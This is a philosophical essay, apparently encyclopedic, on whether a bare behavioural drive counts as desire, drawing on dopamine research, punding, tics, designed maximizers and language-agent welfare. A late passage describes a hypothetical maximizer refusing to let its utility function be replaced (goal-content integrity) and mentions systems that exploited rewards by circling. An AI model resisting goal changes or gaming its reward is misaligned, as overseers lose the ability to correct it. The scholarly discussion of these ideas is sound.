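The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views of moral praise. Kant thought that only people who act from duty deserve it, while Nomy Arpaly thinks that they must act on a desire for what is in fact good. A man might have a bare drive to pull people out of ponds, but feel nothing for them and not think that he ought to help them. Kant would not praise him. Arpaly's answer depends on whether his drive is a desire for something good, such as the swimmers' welfare. Most of us would probably be glad that he was there but wouldn't think he was kind, which suggests that praise requires more than a drive toward a good result.

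### How much depends on the word

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the radio man's state is a desire. Heathwood says that if attraction turned out not to be a form of desire, he would keep his theory of well-being and call himself a "genuine attraction theorist". Smithies and Weiss could likewise accept Chang's wider use of "desire" and restate their view as one about affective desires.

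Other disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "desire". A neo-Humean who thinks the man has a weak reason to turn on a radio disagrees with Quinn about what it makes sense for the man to do. Parfit disagrees with Smithies and Weiss about whether a feeling of attraction can give someone a reason without any belief about value.

The word also matters when it appears in a philosophical principle. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige discusses the view that people can choose means to their ends more or less rationally but that the ends themselves can't be rational or irrational. He says that whether we accept this view will depend on how much we build into the notion of an end. Similarly, whether we accept the principle that desires give people reasons depends on how much we build into the notion of a desire. If the radio man has a desire, he is a counterexample to this principle.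 But if Smithies and Weiss are right that he has none, a neo-Humean can keep the principle and agree with Quinn that he has no reason to turn on radios.

But neo-Humeans would then have to give up the Humean theory of motivation, as Smithies does. In the wide, behavioural sense of "desire", every intentional action comes from a desire almost by definition, but the radio man casts doubt on whether such desires always give reasons. It is more plausible that desires in the narrow sense always give reasons, but the radio man seems to act intentionally without having a desire of that kind. A philosopher who combined the claim that every intentional action comes from a desire with the claim that desires always give reasons, without noticing the change of sense, could seem to prove that everyone who acts intentionally has some reason for what they do.

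## People who are moved without liking or seeing a point

Pineda-Oliva has wondered whether anyone could be like the radio man, even with a demon's help. Such a person would need a drive that a sight triggers and other concerns can override, with no further purpose or feeling behind it. Some laboratory animals and some patients come fairly close. Researchers studied them to understand addiction and brain disease, not to test theories of desire, and did not compare them with Quinn's case.

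### Rats that pursue what hurts them

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to signal, produced pleasure. As *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts, Roy Wise proposed that the brain translates dopamine signals into experiences of pleasure, euphoria and "yumminess". If he was right, an animal without dopamine should enjoy nothing.

To test this, researchers needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on motivation. As *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains, the amount an animal eats does depend on motivation, because the animal has to approach the food and choose to eat it. So they put a sweet liquid straight into a rat's mouth and watched its face. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

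In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) report that after Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in two brain regions, rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but still licked their lips at sweetness. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine systems of other rats, those rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no more pleasure in it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine produces "wanting", a motivational pull that cues often trigger, and not "liking".

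The rats without dopamine are a little like Strawson's Weather Watchers, because they enjoyed something and did nothing to get it. A rat more like the radio man would pursue something without enjoying it.

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats seek out a metal rod that gave them electric shocks. They made some of the rats' brain cells sensitive to light and used a laser to stimulate these cells whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, then kept as far away as they could and often kicked bedding towards it. The stimulated rats touched it five times on average on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Each shock made them flinch, as it did the control rats, but they soon came back. When the experimenters put a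 barrier in the way, all five of the stimulated rats they tested climbed over it.

Perhaps the laser felt good and the rats put up with the shocks to get it. The rod would then be a means to something else, which Quinn rules out. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, tested this by letting rats turn on the laser without shocks. About 60% did so, and the rest showed no interest. Yet the uninterested rats had taken about 14 shocks a session from the rod, compared with about 17 for the others and fewer than two for control rats. Only 11 rats were uninterested, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of liking the laser. But Warlow and colleagues also found that rats ignored a nearly identical rod that gave no shocks, even though the laser came on near it, which is hard to explain if they were after the laser.

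The stimulated rats therefore meet two of Quinn's conditions fairly well. They pursued something they didn't seem to like, and apparently not for the sake of anything else. But they were harder to deter than the radio man. He stays away from radios wired with explosives, while they kept returning to a rod that hurt them.

It is also unclear whether the rats lacked any feeling of attraction, since they hovered over the rod and chewed it. A rat might find the rod alluring until it hurts, and on Smithies and Weiss's theory such a rat would want the rod. The experiments show that rats can pursue something without enjoying it, but rats can't report how the rod seemed to them before they touched it.

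Some scientists also expect wanting and liking to go together. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls their separation "apparent" and describes Edmund Rolls's theory that a single specification of a goal explains both why an animal works for something and how the animal feels when it gets it. Rolls thinks this arrangement is efficient for evolution. That is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together in ordinary life, but the shock rod case suggests that an experimenter can separate them.

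### What people with addictions report

People's own reports partly support the same separation between wanting and liking. According to Robinson and Berridge, people with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as anyone else, even when they are apathetic about getting them. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who became addicted reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

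These drinkers still liked alcohol, so they don't meet one of Quinn's conditions. Most presumably also felt cravings. Robinson and Berridge think only a few people with addictions get no significant pleasure from the drug, and that in a few extreme cases people may want something they don't like at all.

In other respects, addiction is more like the radio man's state than it might seem. People addicted to drugs find money, track down sellers and negotiate with them, so their beliefs guide what they do. They can sometimes resist, and they respond to threats and incentives. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until it is nearly over.

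The closest human parallel comes from an experiment that offered cocaine users two buttons. One delivered a dose of cocaine too low to produce any pleasure or arousal they could report, or any change in the heart and circulation the researchers could detect. The other delivered salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were trying each equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

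They felt nothing for that button and saw nothing good in it. But they didn't know that they favoured it, whereas the radio man presumably knows that he is trying to turn the radio on. They may also have pressed both buttons hoping for cocaine, which they wanted in the ordinary way. If Carruthers is right that pleasure can be unconscious, the drug may have given them some pleasure they didn't notice.

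### Punding

Some people with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that boost dopamine spend hours handling, sorting or dismantling objects for no apparent reason. Doctors call this *punding*. *Punding Behavior as a Red Flag for Dementia* repeats Friedman's 1994 description of a 65-year-old man who kept adding up tables of numbers.

In *Patterns of Neuropsychological Profile and Cortical Thinning in Parkinson's Disease with Punding*, 10 of the 186 patients who answered a questionnaire (5.4%) reported punding. For seven, it had begun within six months of an increase in their medication, and those on higher doses tended to have more severe symptoms. For eight, the activity was closely related to a former job or hobby.

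*Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* gives other estimates of how common punding is, ranging from 1.4% of Parkinson's patients in general to 14% of those on higher doses of levodopa. The review suggests that many patients keep quiet about it. It reports that pleasure and reward are not their main motives, and that they often find the activity unrewarding and disruptive. They lose sleep and neglect their responsibilities because of it, yet they become impatient, anxious or annoyed when someone interrupts them.

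*Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* rules out anxiety and obsession as motives too, but describes an "intense fascination" with the objects. It adds that patients know their behaviour is inappropriate and don't stop even when they injure themselves.

Someone with punding who sorts screws all night, with no use for sorted screws and no enjoyment of sorting them, meets Quinn's conditions about purpose and pleasure. But fascination is a feeling, and a fascinated person is more like someone whose attention keeps turning to what she wants than like the radio man. Punding also seems much harder to override than the radio man's drive.

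Punding also differs from the radio man's drive in that it doesn't aim at a result. A patient whose friend finished sorting the screws would probably be annoyed, or tip them out and start again, whereas the radio man is done once the radio is on. The belief-guided version of the action-based theory therefore makes it easier to say that the radio man has a desire than to say what the patient desires, unless it is just to go on sorting.

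### Using whatever is at hand

The mere sight of an object moves Quinn's radio man to act, and a closer parallel to this is what the French neurologist Lhermitte called *utilization behaviour*. In 1983 he described patients with frontal lobe damage who used whatever he put in front of them. According to *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014), Lhermitte would bring an object such as a glass within reach of a patient's hand. A healthy person would be expected to ask what to do with it, but these patients took hold of it and used it.

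A patient might reasonably think that a doctor who hands him a glass wants him to use it, and using it would then have the ordinary point of cooperating. Shallice and his colleagues tried to avoid this by placing objects to one side while the patient was busy with another task, and found that utilization could still occur. But when Besnard and colleagues later tried this method on 30 patients with frontal damage, none used the objects. Three of the 30 did with Lhermitte's method, and 12 did when objects suddenly appeared while the patients were describing everyday activities. Results also vary widely in frontotemporal dementia, where two studies found the behaviour in about four fifths of patients and another never saw it.

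Shallice proposes that seeing a pair of scissors activates a routine for using them, which the frontal lobes would normally hold back. Something similar can happen to healthy people when they aren't paying attention. Robinson and Berridge quote a smoker who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a cigarette. The visitor pointed out that the smoker was smoking a cigarette as he spoke.

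A patient like Lhermitte's might well turn on a radio if someone put it in front of him, and he would meet Quinn's condition of not doing it to hear anything. But he might just as easily pick up a comb and use it, and nothing suggests that he would look for pliers if the radio's knob came off. He responds to what each object is for, while the radio man has a standing drive towards one result. If Shallice is right, the patient's illness has also damaged the control that lets the radio man leave a radio off when other things matter more.

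Iaccarino and colleagues report that these patients notice no mismatch between their actions and their intentions, and claim that they wanted to do what they did. Oddie's radio man, by contrast, denies that he wants to turn on radios. If people can sincerely deny desires they have, like the vain man at the newspaper stand, perhaps they can also claim desires they lack. For example, a patient who finds a glass at his lips may conclude that he must have wanted a drink.

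### Tics and compulsions

Philosophers sometimes use tics to illustrate behaviour without desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, presents a woman's stutter as a mere "behavioral tic". Many people who have tics describe them differently.

Wohlgemuth, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Premonitory urge in tic disorders*, reviewed 155 studies of premonitory urges, the uncomfortable sensations that often build up before a tic and fade after it. Estimates of how many people with tic disorders have these urges range from 37% to 93%, and many see their tics as voluntary responses to the urges. Brandt, Essing and colleagues (2023), in *Premonitory Urge and Tic Severity, Comorbidities, and Quality of Life*, surveyed 291 adults with tics. Of the 232 who felt urges, 97% felt relief after at least one kind of tic. Those who felt relief got it from 85% of their tics. Tension was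 the most common sensation.

Someone who blinks to get rid of tension may, like Quinn's radio man, see nothing good in the act itself. But a silent radio doesn't bother him, whereas she blinks for the relief, so her drive isn't basic. Some compulsive acts are also done for relief, so the drives behind them aren't basic either. People who have both tics and obsessive-compulsive disorder are more likely to report a feeling that something is "not just right", much like the discomfort of someone who can't leave a picture crooked.

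Relief may not explain why tics begin, however. People typically become aware of the urges several years after their tics start. Wohlgemuth and colleagues describe a study of 1,032 people in which 47% of children under ten reported urges, compared with 80% of people aged 12 and over. If a young child blinks without any urge, she isn't doing it for relief. But young children may have urges they don't notice or can't describe. And a tic without any urge would be much like the reflex Copp and Sobel describe.

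Addiction researchers disagree about a similar question. Robbins has compared the feeling that one must take a drug to the urges in Tourette's syndrome, a tic disorder, and suggests that those urges are probably not "motivated". Fouyssac and colleagues think that people take the drug to end the distress of not performing the habitual action. Robinson and Berridge doubt that anyone experiences a relapse as an involuntary tic, but they also deny that the motivation to act has to come from distress. They suggest that dopamine can give an action its own pull, so that a person "wants" to perform the actions involved in taking a drug as well as wanting the drug. If such a pull came with no feeling, it would be very like a bare drive.

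A bare drive might not stay bare for long. Carruthers points out that holding back an urge can take effort, and that this effort is unpleasant. A man with the radio drive might feel nothing about radios until he tried to leave one off, and then find it a relief to turn it on. That relief would give him an ordinary reason to turn it on, so it could be hard to find a real person who fits Quinn's description for more than a few minutes.

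### Which component is the desire

Evidence of this kind can show that pursuit, pleasure, felt urges and favourable judgements do not always occur together. It can also count against particular theories. For instance, the rats that enjoyed sweetness with almost no dopamine make it hard to accept Morillo's claim that dopamine activity is pleasure.

But the evidence doesn't establish which component we should call desire. Robinson and Berridge write "wanting" in quotation marks for this reason. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes an explanation that the marks distinguish "wanting", which need not involve a conscious goal, from wanting in the ordinary sense. So a defender of the action-based theory needs more than the rats at the shock rod to show that desire can occur without liking.

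Philosophers who accept the same findings still disagree about what desire is. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2025) agrees with Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder that desires are states of the brain's reward-learning system. This system predicts how rewarding something will be and then registers how rewarding it is. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the part that registers rewards, while Pober identifies it with the part that predicts them.

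Pober imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he sees one, his mouth waters, and he buys it. But it is far too sweet, and he gets no reward from it. Pober thinks Homer obviously wanted the bar. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it.

The choice affects how we judge people with addictions. All three philosophers accept that addictive drugs make the brain predict more reward than it will get. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that this adds a motivating force that isn't part of the person's desire for the drug, so she is less blameworthy for acting on it. If Pober is right, the extra force is part of the desire, and their argument for blaming her less fails.

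Pober reaches this view by looking for whatever in the brain typically causes intentional action, because he thinks that what desires most typically do is motivate action. Smithies and Weiss would object to that starting point, since they think a desire must also give a person a reason to act. More experiments on dopamine could show whether Pober has found the right cause of action, but not whether we should be looking for that cause.

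## A maximizing drive in a designed system

An engineer who builds a machine to turn on radios can list everything she put into it. She could leave out any liking for the result, any judgement that it is good and any further purpose, and so come close to building what Quinn described. Rats and people with punding are harder to interpret, because a rat cannot report how the shock rod looks to it and people with punding can report only what they notice about themselves.

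She could give the machine a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. Economists use such numbers to represent a person's preferences, but in a machine they can represent anything the engineer can specify, such as how many radios are on. A *maximizer* is a system that picks whichever available action it predicts will yield the most of some quantity. When the result of an action is uncertain, the maximizer calculates the action's *expected utility* by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results.

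The usual example in AI safety is a machine that makes paperclips. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes a hypothetical AI whose utility function values something people would consider almost worthless. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains how such a system could work by supposing that aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or searching for one that produced a lot. A machine could reason the same way without being offered anything, and it could do so about radios too.

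### Three machines

Machine A has a camera, an arm and one rule: if a radio within reach is off, turn the knob. It doesn't predict anything or compare one action with another. If the knob has come off, the arm closes on nothing and repeats the motion.

Machine B has a utility function equal to the number of radios that are on, and it plans. Suppose it stands where two corridors meet and has time to go down only one. It forecasts a probability of 0.9 that corridor 1 contains three silent radios and a probability of 0.5 that corridor 2 contains five, with each corridor otherwise containing none. The expected number of radios is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for corridor 1 and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for corridor 2, so B takes corridor 1. If an engineer then raises the probability for corridor 2 to 0.6, its expected number becomes 3.0, and B goes there instead. The corridors tie when the probability for corridor 2 is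 0.54.

Nothing else about the corridors affects the choice. If corridor 2 ran through a ward of sleeping patients, B would still take it, unless it predicted that a nurse would switch the radios off again.

Machine C has the same planner and utility function, so it takes the same corridors. It also has a model of what is worthwhile, which the engineer has trained on people's opinions. The model rates curing an illness highly and gives a radio's being on, for its own sake, a rating of zero. If someone asks C whether turning on radios is worth doing, it prints "no". But the planner never uses these ratings, so C still sets off to turn on radios.

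On the simplest action-based theory, all three machines want radios to be on, because all three are disposed to turn them on. On the belief-guided version, A probably has no desire, since it is like Copp and Sobel's man whose arm shoots out. B easily meets the definition, because changing a forecast changes its route. C also meets it, since the theory doesn't require an agent to see anything good in what it wants.

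Some philosophers would count B's utility function itself as a desire. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, allows a desire to be a representation of a target state, a ranking of states or an assignment of utilities. Carruthers would probably say that B has only a goal state, which he distinguishes from an affective desire. He thinks that many philosophers confuse the two.

The theory that desires are appearances of goodness is harder to apply to B. An outcome with more radios gets a higher number, and one could say that it therefore looks better to B. Arbital describes a paperclip maximizer in two ways. In the first, the maximizer uses "makes more paperclips" to rank options as people use "is better". In the second, which Arbital treats as deeper, the maximizer has no counterpart of "better". It answers the factual question of how many paperclips each policy would produce, then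 carries out the policy with the highest number.

The deeper view seems to fit B. The figure 2.7 is a forecast of how many radios will be on, and a person could make the same forecast without seeing anything good in radios. Unlike a mere forecast, the figure also makes B go down the corridor, but that only adds a disposition to act, which the radio man already has.

On Stampe and Oddie's view, something can look good to a person who believes it isn't. C could be in a similar position if its rating of zero is like a belief and its utility function is like an appearance. So if B's numbers amount to appearances of goodness, C's probably do too.

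If none of the machines feels anything, theories on which desire requires feelings imply that none of them has a desire. Smithies requires pleasure in what one imagines. B runs through possible futures, which is a little like imagining them, but nothing in its description suggests pleasure.

On Timothy Schroeder's theory, the answer depends on whether the machines learn from reward. If the engineer had produced B by training it with a reward signal each time a radio came on, B would have had the desire during training. If she later switched off the learning and changed nothing else, B would seem to lose the desire but still take exactly the same corridors.

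| To desire something is… | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about | No, unless its camera readings count as beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| for one's attention to keep turning to apparent reasons for it | No | No | No |
| for it to appear good | No | Only if a higher number counts as looking better | Only if a higher number counts as looking better |
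| to be disposed to feel attracted to it | No | No | No |
| to be disposed to like having it | No | No | No |
| to be disposed to feel pleasure in imagining it | No | No | No |
| to use representations of it in reward-based learning | Only if it represents radios and learns from their coming on | Only if radios coming on drive its learning | Only if radios coming on drive its learning |

Millikan and Papineau define desires by their biological functions. A machine has none, so it has no desires on their definition, though they could count an engineer's purposes instead. In *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, Shaw (2020) defends the view that basic desires have the biological function of attuning people to their reasons for action. Counting the engineer's purposes would do less to give B desires on this view, because B's engineer designed it to get radios on, not to respond to reasons.

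### Language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, ask whether some real AI systems have desires. They focus on *language agents*, which are programs built around a text-generating system called a large language model. Each program keeps written records of its observations and goals, and uses the model to turn these records into plans.

Their main example is an early one, a simulated town called Smallville. Each of its agents starts with a short written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds the agent's observations to its memory, then has the model score them for importance, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident of the town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked the answers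 into its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a desire here is a sentence in the agent's memory that describes what the agent wants. On the belief-guided theory, the agent wants the party because it is disposed to do what would bring the party about if its records were true. *Interpretationists* such as Daniel Dennett, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they are a good way to explain its behaviour, should agree, since little else would explain those conversations. Jerry Fodor held that a desire is an inner representation with a meaning and the right causal powers, and a sentence in the agent's memory has both. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think Lewis's method of defining mental states by platitudes gives the same result, because the designers made the records work as people ordinarily suppose beliefs and desires do.

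They add that some of these theories are broad enough to include much simpler systems. On Stalnaker's theory, even a simple program trained by reward could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. But they doubt that an interpretationist would find beliefs and desires useful in explaining an earthworm, and they consider self-driving cars much less like adult humans than language agents are. Machine B is presumably more like the cars than the language agents.

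Not every theory implies that language agents have desires. *Psychofunctionalists*, who define mental states by their roles in a scientific theory of the human mind, may deny that these agents have desires because they work so differently from humans. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks belief partly involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness could at most be a borderline believer. And if desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, an agent that can't be conscious can't have desires.

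Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept these implications but doubt that desire requires feeling. They find it conceivable that a desire to do her duty could move someone without any pleasure. They also argue that if an advanced alien species made contact with humanity, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

The example about duty won't move Smithies, who thinks that Feldman's follower of Kant acts without a desire. The aliens are a better example, because it would be odd not to say that visitors negotiating for our water "want" it. But our evidence would be the aliens' behavior, just as our evidence for the radio man's drive is his behavior. Smithies and Weiss could say that we would know the aliens had motivational states, but would only be assuming that they had desires like ours.

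### From desires to welfare

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that if language agents have desires, things can go well or badly for them. On the desire-satisfaction theory, getting what one wants is a *welfare good*, something that makes a life go better for the one who lives it. They also hold that anything capable of possessing a welfare good is a welfare subject, a principle they call *Simple Connection*. It follows that a language agent with desires has welfare, whether or not it is conscious.

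They don't claim to have proved this, and they think the uncertainty may be permanent. But they compare our position with that of someone who can win ten dollars by pressing a button that may torture the figure on a video screen. There is a 10% chance that the figure is a real person and a 90% chance that it is only a robotic dummy. Pressing the button is clearly wrong, and they consider it reasonable to be at least 10% confident that some existing AI systems have welfare.

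The radio man casts doubt on the step from desire to welfare, since he seems no better off when a radio comes on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention his case in a footnote, and they discuss Heathwood's solution, which is to count only desires in the genuine-attraction sense. They suggest that an AI system might meet this condition, since perhaps an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it reaches that action by reasoning towards its basic goals. Habit wouldn't qualify, and neither would addiction, in which a chemical hijacks the system that normally produces desires.

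This suggestion gives strange results in one of Heathwood's cases. A smoker resolves to quit because he knows cigarettes cause cancer, and for a month he resists almost constant cravings. Heathwood says he has a bad month, because smoking is what appeals to him and he doesn't smoke. But the suggestion implies that he is genuinely attracted to abstaining, because he arrived at it by reasoning about his health, and not to smoking, because he craves it as an addict. The theory would then imply that he had a good month. Heathwood's examples support a different distinction from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, though theirs may be useful.

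The suggestion also has trouble with the radio man. When he goes out for batteries, he is reasoning towards a basic goal, so he would count as genuinely attracted to buying them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the goal itself came about abnormally. But a goal that is abnormal in a person may be normal in a machine whose engineer put it there. Turning on a radio would then benefit B but not the man, although they have much the same drive and neither gets anything out of satisfying it.

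A defender could reply that different things are good for different kinds of being, as with cats and people. That reply fits *perfectionism*, the view that a creature does well by developing the capacities of its kind. It fits less naturally with the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants.

A similar difficulty affects one of the main reasons for accepting a desire theory at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini appeal to Peter Railton's idea that what is good for a person must connect with what she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive". Heathwood cites the same passage and points out that Railton is talking about attraction, not about a disposition to act. If so, Railton's idea supports only a desire theory that excludes the radio man's drive, and probably B's.

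The radio man can presumably enjoy his dinner like anyone else, so his problem isn't a lack of consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that adding consciousness to a system wouldn't by itself give it welfare. They imagine a being that behaves exactly as a human does but has no experiences, and that then gains one unchanging experience, either of a white visual field or of mild pleasure. They think this wouldn't affect whether satisfying its desires was good for it, and they infer that consciousness isn't an extra requirement for welfare.

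In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit objects that the added pleasure is unconnected to the being's desires. Veit thinks that if a future AI wanted to help people and felt satisfaction when it succeeded, its success would be good for it. Veit also rejects Simple Connection. Health is plausibly a welfare good, but a healthy plant doesn't have welfare. Veit also imagines learning of an unconscious effort to reach a goal that had no conscious appeal, and says reaching it wouldn't seem like an improvement.

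Veit's last example is close to the radio man, and both suggest that being conscious isn't enough to benefit from getting something. One may also need some feeling for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a view like this, on which only a special class of desires affects welfare, ad hoc. It would be ad hoc if its only purpose were to exclude machines, but the radio man, the smoker and Lois at the museum are all human, and each case gives a reason to accept it.

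This weakens the argument from desire without showing that language agents have no welfare. They might be conscious, since some theories of consciousness have requirements that are fairly easy to meet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that agents could have other goods, such as knowledge and achievement, which don't depend on attraction. They argue only for a significant probability that language agents have welfare, so a reader could agree with Quinn and Heathwood about the radio man and still be reluctant to press the button.

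### A drive with nothing to oppose it

The radio man presumably has friends, meals and a job to think about, and turning on radios looks pointless in light of these concerns. B, a maximizer, has no other concerns, and this difference could affect our judgements about both. B can't disown its drive as Hubin's unwilling addict disowns a craving, because it has no values that the drive could conflict with. But it hasn't endorsed the drive in Shemmer's sense either, because it has no policies about its own desires.

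Perhaps the man's drive seems to give him no reason to turn on radios only because we compare it with everything else in his life. A neo-Humean could say that B does have a reason to turn them on, because there is nothing else for it to do.

To test this, suppose an illness gradually removes the man's interest in his friends, work and food, until only the drive is left. Turning on radios doesn't seem to become more sensible as he gets worse. If he had no reason to do it when he was well, losing his other interests hasn't given him one. This suggests that Quinn's verdict doesn't depend on the contrast with the man's other concerns, though it is hard to imagine a person in this state without pitying him, which we need not do with B.

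B would also hold on to its drive in a way the man wouldn't. Suppose the engineer lets B choose whether to keep its utility function or replace it with one that counts vases. B expects to turn on 2.7 radios if it keeps the function and none if it switches, so it keeps the function. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this *goal-content integrity* and argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

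The radio man, by contrast, could take a pill that ended his drive and never miss it. He doesn't refuse the pill because his drive is narrower than B's. It concerns the silent radio in front of him, while B's utility function covers radios it has never seen, including those it might turn on next year. B refuses the change because refusing is another way of getting radios on. Its refusal therefore isn't a sign that its drive gives it reasons, though it might look like one on Shemmer's argument that a desire that gives someone a reason to act also gives her a reason to keep it.

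The fact that an engineer chose B's utility function doesn't show that B has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a marionette has no mental states because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. B is different because its engineer may never have thought about corridor 1. Similarly, the man's drive is no less his own if a demon gave it to him.

C resembles the radio man more closely than B does, because part of C rates C's own pursuit as worthless. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung describes a more advanced system of this kind. It might answer questions about what it ought to do better than anyone, and write excellent papers on ethics, without being motivated by its conclusions. If its only final goal was to make paperclips, it would normally have no motive to change that goal to fit its answers.

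People seem to revise their final goals, so one might expect a very intelligent machine to do so too. Dung replies that we might think of people's final goals as their basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. A hunger striker fits this quite well, since she refuses to eat but is still hungry. The radio man is in much the same position when he leaves a radio off because the baby is asleep.

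However, C can't do even that. Its ratings never reach its planner, so it would wake the baby. The engineer could make C more like Quinn's man by connecting the two. C would then pursue whatever its model rated highly, and turn on radios only when nothing worthwhile was at stake. This version would stop to help a patient in corridor 1, but on a quiet afternoon it would still turn on radios that it rated at zero.

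The connection also makes it easier to say that C judges radios to be worthless. Dung explains that, on a strong form of *moral internalism*, a person sincerely judges that she ought to do something only if she has some reason or motivation to do it. A philosopher with a similar view about what is worthwhile would say that the original C doesn't judge activities to be worthwhile or worthless, and only predicts which ones people would call worthwhile. The connected version does act on its ratings, except when it has nothing better to do than turn on radios.

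It is less clear whether the original C acts under compulsion. List thinks an agent controls an action if its beliefs, desires and similar states make the difference to what it does, and that someone acting from compulsion lacks this control. If a utility function is a desire, C seems to have control, because a different utility function would make it act differently. But we would probably call a person compulsive if he thought an activity worthless and kept doing it whatever the consequences. We expect people's judgements about what is worth doing to have some influence on them, and the original C has no mechanism for such influence.

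### Final goals without desires

Bostrom's paper is the usual source for the idea that a very capable machine could have a pointless goal. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, one that a system pursues for its own sake. His examples are an AI that only counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates the decimal places of pi forever. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends. An engineer could make B much more intelligent in this sense without changing its utility function.

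One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is really good, and that this belief would move it to pursue the good. Bostrom notes that the Humean theory of motivation blocks the objection, because on that theory beliefs can't move anyone without a desire. But he doesn't think the thesis depends on the Humean theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

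Bostrom also allows for a system so alien that it has "no clear functional analogues" of beliefs and desires. The orthogonality thesis could still be true if someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal, so he doesn't need to decide whether B's utility function is a desire. Smithies can also accept the thesis, although he denies that every action comes from a desire. It is less clear what "motivated" means for such a system. Bostrom may mean little more than that it reliably steers towards some result, which is about all Quinn tells us about the radio man.

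Dung finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get as much reward as it can. Engineers can choose almost any reward and produce a system that is good at getting it. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because they could collect rewards that way without playing the game as intended. Dung calls the reward function a final goal only in a modest sense, using talk of goals to describe patterns of behaviour. It is also unclear whether engineers could choose rewards as freely when training much broader abilities.

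Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from rationality because some philosophers use "rational" in a more demanding way. He mentions Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a radio man could be brilliant at finding radios and have no reason to turn them on.

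The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro uses the word "drive" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom has a reservation about the word because it suggests a felt tug that a person might resist by willpower. He remarks that nobody would normally say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although most have good instrumental reasons to do so. His warning also applies to B. A bare drive has no felt tug, so B feels no pull towards the corridor while it waits for its forecasts.

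A drive can steer behaviour whether or not it rationalizes that behaviour. B's route depends on its forecasts and its utility function, and would be the same even if every philosopher agreed that B had no desire and no reason to go anywhere. Arbital points out that defining "intelligent" to exclude a paperclip maximizer wouldn't change what the maximizer does or how powerful it is. A nurse who wants to keep B out of her ward can lock the door or ask the engineer to change the utility function. Persuading B that radios are pointless wouldn't keep it out, since the original C already rates them at zero and would come in anyway.

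## Drives and evaluations in trained language models

Nobody can point to a utility function in a large language model and say what it counts, as the engineer who built the three machines could. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that developers first adjust a model until it is good at predicting the next word of existing texts, then adjust it again so that it tends to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. Neither stage writes a goal into the model. Training leaves only dispositions to produce some texts rather than others, and any desires the model has must somehow consist in these dispositions.

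Goldstein and Levinstein think nearly every theory of desire requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models have the representations, but they leave open whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them.

A bare drive would be even harder to find. The engineer could change Machine C's rating of radios from zero to a hundred and watch C take the same corridor, which would show that the rating did not affect the choice. Ideally, researchers would run a similar experiment on a language model, changing how it evaluates something it pursues and seeing whether the pursuit changed. Most of the available evidence is less direct and comes from models that produce something they also judge to be wrong, and from comparisons between a model's choices and its judgements.

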